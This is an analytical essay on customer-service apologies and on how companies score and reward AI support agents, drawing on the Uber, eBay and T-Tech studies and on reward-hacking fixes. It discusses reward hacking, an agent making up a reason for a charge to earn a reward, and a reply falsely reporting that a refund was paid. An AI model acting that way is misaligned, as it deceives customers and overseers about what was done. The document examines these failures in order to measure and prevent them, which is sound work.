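Halperin and colleagues designed the experiment around a theory of apologies as signals. A customer can't see whether a company is reliable, so she looks for actions that reliable companies take more often than unreliable ones. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company is reliable. If every company apologises after every failure, an apology tells her nothing and her estimate stays at 60 percent. Now suppose that 80 percent of reliable companies send a coupon after a failure but only 40 percent of unreliable ones do. Once she receives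 a coupon, her estimate should rise to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.64 = 75 percent

Reliable companies have more reason to pay for the coupon because their customers are likely to stay, whereas an unreliable company would soon lose the customer anyway. By this reasoning, a language model that apologises to everyone at no cost to the company should persuade nobody, and training the model to apologise more often makes each apology less informative.

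The theory also predicts that repeated apologies can do harm, because each one implies a promise to do better. To test this, Halperin and colleagues gave some riders who had received a commitment apology a second or third one after further late trips. Apologies without a coupon still had no significant effect. A second apology with a coupon did no better than no new message. A third with a coupon lowered spending in the following week, compared with riders who also had three late trips but got only two apologies with coupons. The harm appeared with apologies that included a coupon and promised improvement, so it may not apply to a chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry" three times in one conversation.

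#### From late trips to unpaid refunds

The apologies in the Uber emails were mild, and none of the published subject lines or main texts contains the word "sorry". Only about 30 percent of recipients opened the emails. If the wording affected only those recipients, its effect on them was more than three times the average in the table. Uber's marketing department wrote the messages and a computer sent them, so the experiment did not test replies from a human agent or a chatbot.

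The riders also hadn't asked for anything. Someone who writes in about a missing £40 and gets only sympathy may be angrier than a rider who gets an unexpected email about a late trip. The coupon was only a partial remedy, since it couldn't give riders their time back, and it worked partly as a discount on the next trip. However, Halperin and colleagues found that a $5 coupon after a late trip raised spending more than a $5 coupon sent at a random time, although the two offers had different terms. They also cite a similar experiment at the ride-sharing company Via, where a coupon after a bad ride raised spending and an apology alone had no significant effect.

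Three of the four authors worked for Uber at the time, but their contract gave the company no right to review the manuscript beforehand. Halperin and colleagues (2022) later published the study in *The Economic Journal* with the same main conclusions.

### Apologies and withdrawn ratings on eBay

A smaller experiment found that an apology worked much better than money at persuading buyers to withdraw a neutral or negative rating. For *The Power of Apology* (2009), Abeler, Calaki and colleagues worked with a large seller on eBay's German website. The seller emailed buyers who had left such a rating and asked them to withdraw it, which eBay allowed at the time if both sides agreed. Abeler and colleagues randomly assigned all 632 buyers who left one between November 2007 and April 2008 to receive an apology, an offer of €2.50 or an offer of €5. The buyers did not know they were in an experiment.

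| Seller's email | Buyers who withdrew their rating |
|---|---|
| Apology | 44.8% |
| Offer of €2.50 | 19.3% |
| Offer of €5 | 22.9% |

The average order cost €23.20 including postage, so €5 was not trivial. Buyers of more expensive goods were less willing to accept the money, and the share who withdrew fell by about 5 percentage points for every extra €10 in price. Price did not clearly affect how well the apology worked, although only about a fifth of the buyers received one.

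The emails differed in more than the apology. In the published example of the apology, the seller expressed concern, explained that a manufacturer had sent the wrong goods, and said they hoped to resolve the matter together. The other emails gave no apology or explanation. They offered money in return for withdrawing the rating, and buyers had to send their bank details to get it. Halperin and colleagues suggest some buyers may have seen this as a bribe. Abeler and colleagues compared a friendly explanation with a rather blunt deal, so their result doesn't show that customers prefer an apology to a refund. No group got only a simple request to withdraw the rating, so the study also can't show how many buyers would have agreed without an apology or money.

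The apology also cost the company nothing, so under the signalling theory buyers should have ignored it. Abeler and colleagues suggest that an apology may trigger a habit of forgiving, or that buyers imagined the sender felt ashamed, though the sender was an employee paid to write such emails. The email was written in the first person, which would have encouraged that impression. If the impression mattered, the same words might have less effect on customers who know that a machine wrote them.

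The apology improved the seller's public record without changing the quality of the original purchase. If 1,000 buyers who had left poor ratings responded as buyers did in the experiment, about 552 of those ratings would remain after an apology and about 771 after an offer of €5. Future buyers would see a better record after the apologies, even if just as many parcels had arrived late. Abeler and colleagues warn that a rating system may become less useful if people can withdraw their ratings, and note that eBay had since removed that option.

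### When a rating changes but later behaviour doesn't

If words can change a rating without changing what customers do later, a company can't use ratings alone to decide whether an apology was enough. It would also need to track what the same customers do for weeks after the conversation.

The two experiments are consistent with this split but don't establish it. Apologies changed ratings on eBay and didn't raise later spending at Uber. But Abeler and colleagues don't report whether buyers who withdrew a rating bought from the seller again, and Halperin and colleagues don't report how riders rated Uber after the emails. The eBay apology may have brought buyers back, and the Uber emails may have made riders feel better briefly. The experiments also differed in the failures, the messages and the offers of money. The eBay test was easier for an apology to pass, because changing a rating takes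 a customer almost no effort, while another purchase costs money.

The Alibaba experiment that Ni and colleagues describe is better evidence on this point because ratings rose but repeat contacts did not fall. However, the AI assistant changed more than the human agents' courtesy. A direct test would randomly vary both the apology and the remedy, then record each customer's rating and any repeat contact or purchase.

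### Cheerfulness from a machine

An apology or a cheerful remark may have a different effect when customers know that it comes from software. In *Bots with Feelings*, Han, Yin and Zhang report three laboratory experiments on positive emotion expressed by AI agents and human employees. They propose that an AI agent's cheerfulness affects a customer's evaluation of the service in two ways. The customer picks up some of the cheerfulness through emotional contagion, which improves the evaluation. But if she doesn't expect a machine to have feelings, the cheerfulness seems wrong and can lower the evaluation.

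Han, Yin and Zhang found that positive emotion improved evaluations less when it came from an AI agent than when it came from a person, and that violated expectations helped to explain the difference. In an invented example, catching the speaker's cheerfulness adds 0.4 points to a customer's rating of either a human or a chatbot. Surprise at the emotion takes away 0.1 points for the human and 0.4 for the chatbot. The same cheerful words therefore raise the human's rating by 0.3 points and leave the chatbot's unchanged.

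The size of the second effect varied with the relationship a customer wanted with the agent. Some people want a friendly relationship, while others want a straightforward transaction. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) points out that a company usually can't tell which kind of customer it has at the start of a conversation.

These experiments don't establish how customers react to Reply A, because they tested positive emotion rather than sympathy after a failure, and compared evaluations of the service rather than refunds or later purchases. The sessions took place in 2019 and 2020, according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*, before most people had used a chatbot based on a large language model. Since then, customers may have become used to warm replies from machines, which would weaken the effect of surprise, or grown tired of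 them.

### Apologies from language-model chatbots

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence about language-model chatbots. Its 162 participants saw conversations in which a chatbot had made a mistake with a fictional user called Alice. It had given the wrong time for a reservation, invented a research citation or recommended careers based on her gender. The participants then chose between pairs of apologies. For the reservation, the three versions were roughly as follows.

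| Type | What came before the corrected time |
|---|---|
| Rote | "I'm sorry." |
| Explanatory | An apology, and an admission that the chatbot had overlooked the time zone |
| Empathic | A stronger apology, and an acknowledgement of the confusion and inconvenience |

Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology, but they favoured the empathic one after the biased careers advice and had no clear preference after the invented citation. The bare "I'm sorry" is closest to the formulaic apology that many service systems produce. Ashktorab and colleagues argue that such a scripted apology can serve as ordinary politeness but may be insulting after serious harm. Their argument is philosophical, and their experiment didn't test it because none of the mistakes did Alice lasting damage.

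In every version, the chatbot also corrected its mistake and Alice thanked it. Ashktorab and colleagues kept the correction the same to isolate the effect of the apology, so their results show which words go best with a remedy, not whether words can replace one. The participants were also choosing on Alice's behalf, with nothing of their own at stake. For the double charge, the results suggest that Reply B might be better with a sentence about what went wrong. But if a company rewarded explanations in training, an agent that didn't know why the customer had paid twice could earn the reward by making up a reason.

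When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants whether chatbots have human-like minds, about two-thirds of the written explanations described them as lacking qualities such as emotions or consciousness. This fits Han, Yin and Zhang's account of why customers may find emotion from a machine odd. However, the participants still preferred the empathic apology when the mistake was about fairness.

Ashktorab and colleagues also cite earlier research on robots and other interactive systems. In one study, an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation did more for trust and willingness to return than compensation alone, though compensation may have produced more immediate satisfaction. This is nearly the opposite of what the eBay and Uber results together suggest, but willingness to return is only a stated intention, whereas Halperin and colleagues measured what riders spent. In another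 study, people liked robots more when they apologised, but thought a robot more capable if it also offered a plan to correct the mistake.

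## Scoring replies by what was done

Uber could judge its apologies by what riders spent afterwards. A support desk can also check whether a human had to take over, whether the customer came back, and whether the payment system shows a refund. Warm phrasing affects these measures less than it affects a sentiment score, but it still has some influence because most of them record how a conversation ended. A customer who believes an empty promise may end the conversation the same way as one who gets her £40.

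### Closure, thanks and silence

The simplest measure is the share of conversations that close without a human. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, call this automation. They track returning customers separately, because a closed conversation may not have solved the customer's problem. A company can raise automation by making a human harder to reach, without helping any more customers.

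Some support platforms count many of these closures as resolutions. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution for its AI agent, Fin, so its definition of a resolution affects what businesses pay as well as what their dashboards show. Intercom counts a confirmed resolution when the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and an assumed resolution when she leaves without asking for more help. A customer who leaves in frustration also counts, unless Fin detects her frustration and passes her to a human.

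Intercom makes some exceptions. It deducts the resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. A reply to a greeting doesn't count as an answer, and if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't respond, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned. The last rule is sensible, but it means that an agent selected for its resolution rate scores better by ending with a statement than with a question, even when it needs an order number to find the double charge. Reply A ends with an offer that needs no response, so if the software accepts the reply as an answer, the customer's silence would count in its favour.

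A conversation can also count as resolved if a human colleague replies after Fin. Intercom's team confirmed this, correcting an earlier statement, after the forum user bosbeest (2025) complained in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Intercom's criterion is whether the customer asked for more help, but there is an exception. If a customer asks for a human, the company has set Fin to collect details first, and the customer then stops replying, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved.

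Intercom's reports list confirmed, assumed, escalated and abandoned conversations separately, as Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent reporting*. Managers can therefore at least distinguish customers who said thanks from those who didn't reply.

Zendesk, another support platform, adds a model judge. It says it credits its chatbots with an automated resolution after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation has found the reply relevant. Zendesk also describes a language model that verifies conversations flagged as resolved, and its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* introduces separate figures for "contained" and "verified" resolutions. Verification is better than relying on silence alone, but a reply can be relevant without solving the problem, such as an apology for a double charge that comes without a refund.

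Silence can also mean that the customer is waiting for the company. In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one client reported checking 100 tickets and finding that about 30 percent had not in fact been resolved automatically. The client said that in busy periods a response can take longer than 72 hours. This is one company's informal count, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

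### Repeat contact

Repeat contact is the share of customers who come back within a set time, ideally about the same problem. It counts some of the people whom a closure figure records as helped. Suppose 1,000 customers report a double charge and an agent refunds 500 of them. Of the other 500, 200 ask for a human, 100 write "ok thanks" because they expect a refund, and 200 leave without replying. Of the last two groups, 300 people in all, 90 later return to the same conversation and 60 phone the company instead.

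| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Closed without a human at first | 80% |
| Closed, minus customers who returned to the same conversation | 71% |
| Closed, minus customers who returned by any route | 65% |
| Refund paid | 50% |

The last gap, of 15 percentage points, is made up of customers who gave up or never noticed the missing money, so a count of returning customers can't include them.

The length of the window also matters. After the false report of a refund in Reply C, the customer has no reason to write again until she checks her statement, perhaps a week later, so a 48-hour window would miss her. A company can also lower repeat contact by making it tedious to write in, and the measure can be unfair to a good agent if it includes customers who return with a new question.

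### A reward based on checked facts

Stoianov and colleagues at the technology company T-Tech tried to reward an agent for giving correct and useful information. Their agent answers questions about a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. It can look up customers' applications and the programme's rules, but it can't change anything or pay anyone.

An agent that copied human operators' past replies would learn to state facts it had no way of checking, because operators can see records that the agent can't. Stoianov and colleagues had GPT-5.2 split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and look for each one in the agent's sources. It found full support for 74.8 percent. The true share is probably higher, because in a check of 100 examples about a third of the gaps it reported were false alarms.

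They then trained Qwen3.6-27B on 4,270 past conversations, using only the supported claims as targets. The reward for a written reply is

R = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + r) × w₁ × w₂

The terms are:

- p, precision: how well the evidence that the agent looked up supports the facts in its reply;
- c, coverage: how fully the reply includes the operator's supported claims, with a lower ceiling if it misses the customer's need;
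- r: a bonus of up to 0.2 for reading the relevant rules, which shrinks if precision is low;
- w₁: a factor between 0.4 and 1 that falls when the reply breaks a rule or misses the customer's need;
- w₂: a factor that falls when the output is malformed or far too long.

A reply without factual claims contains nothing false, so it could get full marks for precision. Stoianov and colleagues therefore cap its precision score at 0.6.

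To apply the formula to the double charge, suppose the agent can pay refunds, the payment log counts as evidence, and the operator's reply reported the £40 refund and its reference number. No rules need looking up, so r is 0. The replies are short enough for w₂ to be 1.

| Reply | p | c | p × (0.3 + 0.7c) | w₁ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sympathy only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
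| B: refund paid and reported | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: refund reported but not paid | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reply A's factor is 0.91 because of the penalty for entirely missing the customer's need. If it also broke a mandatory rule, such as one requiring a check of the payment record, the factor could drop to 0.61 and the reward to 0.11. Adding an apology to Reply B would leave its reward at 1. Some courtesy can help, because the check on the customer's need covers whether the reply acknowledges her frustration.

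Reply C scores low because the reward multiplies its components. The reply contains everything the operator said, so a reward for coverage alone would give it full marks. The study's offline tests show the same weakness. For each version, a GPT-5.5 judge checked answers to 500 conversations for unsupported or distorted facts and broken rules. A second check recorded whether the outcome addressed the customer's need.

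| Version of the agent | Answers with a fault | Customer's need addressed | Conversations given a written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Rewarded for precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Rewarded for coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Training for precision alone produced cautious replies that left out what customers needed, while training for coverage alone produced full replies with many faults. The untrained model did best at addressing the customer's need, though more than two-thirds of its answers had a fault. So an agent can also score well on the check for need without being right.

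GPT-5.5 also supplied judgements during training, so the agent may have learned to write replies that GPT-5.5 rates well. Three other judges also found fewer faults in the final agent than in one trained to copy GPT-5.5's conversations, but the fault rates they gave the final agent ranged from 1.5 to 9.5 percent.

#### Where Reply A could still win

When an agent can't fulfil a request, passing the customer to a human is often the right response. But the reward for a handover is zero unless the customer's last message contains words that suggest she wants a human, or the case needs neither the rules nor a customer-data lookup. A customer who just asks for a £40 refund may meet neither condition, in which case Reply A would earn 0.16 and a sensible handover 0.

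Stoianov and colleagues trained the agent with a version of GRPO, again in groups of eight. If Reply A earns 0.16 and the other seven attempts at the conversation earn 0, the average is 0.02 and Reply A is 0.14 above it. Training then reinforces Reply A only slightly, because this version doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. The version that Lyu and colleagues studied does, so a lone rewarded answer gets the same large advantage whether it earned 0.16 or 1.

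### Better presentation, fewer closed conversations

Before settling on the final reward, the T-Tech team tried rewarding the agent for answering the way operators do. They sorted conversations into 15 scenarios and gave each a template with a model answer and an expected order of points. A judge scored how well each reply matched the template's sequence, level of detail and tone, and was told to ignore whether the customer's particular facts were correct. Other parts of the reward still checked the facts.

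On 1,500 pairs of answers, the judge agreed reasonably well with the majority of three human annotators (kappa 0.63). It chose the template version over the final version in 74.2 percent of 415 votes, not counting ties.

Then both versions answered real customers in a nine-day trial that randomly assigned 19,118 people to one of five agents. Professional assessors, who didn't know which agent they were reading, checked 800 conversations from each of the three trained agents for critical errors.

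| Agent | Closed without a human | Operators' time per customer, compared with the old bot | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot with fixed scripts | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| Trained to copy GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Template version | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Final version | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The version whose answers looked better closed fewer conversations and made about three times as many critical errors, roughly 22 in 800 compared with 7. A company that relied on the offline comparison would have chosen the worse agent, even after checking its judge against human readers.

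The trial doesn't show that matching templates caused the difference, because the two rewards differed in several ways. The template version combined precision with a blend of 70 percent template score and 30 percent customer's need. The final version used coverage of supported claims instead of that blend and gave precision more weight. It also had ten specific checks drawn from assessors' complaints, rather than one overall mark for following the rules, and the penalties for long or malformed output.

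A narrower comparison is available only offline. When the team replaced coverage with the blend and kept the rest of an earlier reward, the share of answers with a fault rose from 17.2 to 23.5 percent, while the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need rose from 59.1 to 72.4 percent. This suggests that rewarding presentation made answers less factually accurate, though the blend also included the score for need. The template version gave a written answer in 78 percent of the offline conversations, and the final version did so in 89 percent. This could explain part of the gap in closures, since the remaining outcomes include handovers to humans.

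The template score combined tone with structure and detail, so the result is only indirect evidence about apologies and thanks. Closure is also a proxy for solving the customer's problem, since a customer who receives a confident but wrong date for her bonus may leave as contentedly as one who receives the right date. The final version's low rate of critical errors makes its closures more believable.

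### Fewer returning customers, slightly lower ratings

Stoianov and colleagues next compared the final version with the old bot for eight days, with about 17,600 conversations in each group.

| Measure | Old bot | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
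| Reviewed conversations with any error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average customer rating (out of 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Fewer of the new agent's customers came back, so putting customers off probably doesn't by itself explain why it closed more conversations. But the advantage shrank from 5.2 points at two days to 2.9 at five, so some customers may only have come back later. The study doesn't report repeat contact for the template version, so we can't tell whether its customers came back more often than the final version's.

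Customers gave slightly lower ratings to the agent that made errors in about a third as many conversations, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Only about one customer in ten gave a rating. A manager who looked at ratings alone would have seen no reason to prefer that agent. In the weeks after the company adopted the new agent, closure rose to between 84 and 88 percent and the average rating settled at about 4.1, but the mix of customers may have changed.

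The old bot followed a fixed tree of questions, while the new system had a trained model, a better knowledge base and an extra tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The study supports rewarding checked facts over good presentation, but its agent only gives information. An agent that pays refunds would also need a check that the payment went through.

### Penalties written during training

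Some companies will keep a learned score in their training because they can't easily write down what makes a good reply. A common kind is a preference reward model, which learns from pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a four-step method for correcting such a model while it is in use.

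1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the trained model's recent replies with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the replies that scored above average.
2. It describes at most one new habit as a penalty, in terms that a judge can check from one reply and its conversation.
3. A smaller model checks every new reply against all current penalties, and each match takes 0.5 off the reward.
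4. The program drops a penalty once no reply in a batch triggers it.

If a padded reply scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties, its reward falls to 0.4, below a plainer reply's 0.9.

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on counselling conversations and short stories. They used separate benchmarks, graded by a language model, to see whether quality rose with the reward.

| Training | Counselling, best point (1 to 6) | Counselling, near the end | Stories, best point (0 to 100) | Stories, near the end |
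|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the score kept rising after quality had begun to fall. About 60 percent of the counselling replies eventually opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Several habits that Dynalize found in counselling would also be familiar in customer service, such as spending three or more sentences repeating what the person said, or opening with casual filler.

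Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs that showed the bad habits to its original 30,000 and retraining it. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, and the model in training came to exploit mostly different habits. Zhao and colleagues' judge, retrained on near-empty answers, did much better, but only in a test with ten fixed answers.

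Dynalize requires an extra judging pass over every reply, plus regular work by a larger model. It can penalise a habit only after it has appeared, and common habits became rarer but did not disappear. The evidence applies only indirectly to customer service, since the benchmark used simulated patients. The model that graded the results had also proposed the penalties, although two other judges confirmed the gain in counselling.

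Most of these penalties concern style, which is the greater limitation for polite non-answers. An agent may stop echoing and reassuring the customer but still do nothing about the £40. Dynalize could in principle add a penalty for replies that offer sympathy but no next step, since that is visible in the text.

### Editing the reward model directly

Retraining a reward model for each new weakness is slow, so *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's last layer instead. The method applies to models that turn each reply into a list of numbers, h, multiply each number by a weight from a second list, w, and add up the results.

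Liu and colleagues start with pairs in which one reply is good and the other has a deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority, at about the same length. They keep the pairs where the reward model prefers the flawed reply and average the differences in h. The result is a direction v, scaled to length 1, along which flawed replies earn undeserved points. With a single direction, the new weights are

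w_new = w − α (w · v) v

where α sets the strength of the edit. For several types of flaw, the method removes several directions at once.

In a two-number example, w is (2, 1) and v is (1, 0). A good reply with h = (1, 3) scores 5, and a flawed one with h = (3, 1) scores 7. With α at 1, the new weights are (0, 1), so the good reply scores 3 and the flawed one scores 1. A larger α makes the first weight negative, so the feature that used to raise a reply's score now lowers it. Liu and colleagues chose an α above 1 for all eight reward models they edited.

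The edited models preferred the good reply more often on the targeted flaws. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points, but their results for the eight models average to a gain of 24 points, from 62 to 86 percent. They also write that every model improved on other flaws, but their table shows three models falling by 0.4 to 1.9 points. On a wider test of general abilities, most models' overall scores rose, but some abilities declined, with one model's score on hard mathematics comparisons dropping from 36 to 29 percent.

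The category most like a polite non-answer is "style over substance", in which polished writing hides a flaw. The edit didn't target this category, and the models' average score on it fell slightly, from 79.8 to 78.7 percent. A company would need to build its own pairs, for example by matching replies that led to a refund with courteous ones that didn't, and test whether the edit works on them.

HARVE needs no retraining and adds no computation when the model scores a reply. But it requires access to the model's internal numbers, so it won't work on a closed commercial model or on a judge that writes out its verdict. Liu and colleagues didn't use the edited models to train anything. Baldo and colleagues' model quickly developed new habits after a repair, so gains on a fixed set of pairs may not last through training.

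### A procedure for testing a scorer

A company can test a scorer on its own conversations before using it to train or choose an agent. The test needs cases whose outcomes someone has established from the company's records, not from the transcript.

1. **Edit the tone of failed cases.** Take a few hundred replies after which the customer's problem remained unsolved. Make a copy of each with an apology, another with thanks and a closing offer, and another with a restatement of the complaint. Score the originals twice as a baseline, then count how many failed replies rise above the pass mark after each edit.
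2. **Check high scores against the records.** Draw a random sample of conversations that the scorer passed, and look up whether the refund, repair or change took place. Compare the share of failures with the base rate among all conversations.
3. **Compare repeat contact by score band.** Group live conversations by score and find how many customers in each group came back about the same problem, by any channel, within a period long enough for a refund to arrive. Compare similar problems with each other, because customers with hard cases return more often whatever the agent writes.

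In an invented example, a company applies the last two steps to 4,000 complaints about double charges.

| Score | Conversations | Repeat contact within 14 days | Refunds missing in 100 checked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 400 | 45% | 58 |
| 3 | 600 | 33% | 41 |
| 4–5 | 3,000 | 32% | 39 |

This scorer can identify the worst conversations, so a manager could use it to decide which to read first, but it can't tell a middling reply from a good one. The top two bands differ by one point in repeat contact and by two missing refunds, and both differences are well within chance. If the company trained an agent to move from 3 to 5, it would have no reason to expect more customers to get their money back.
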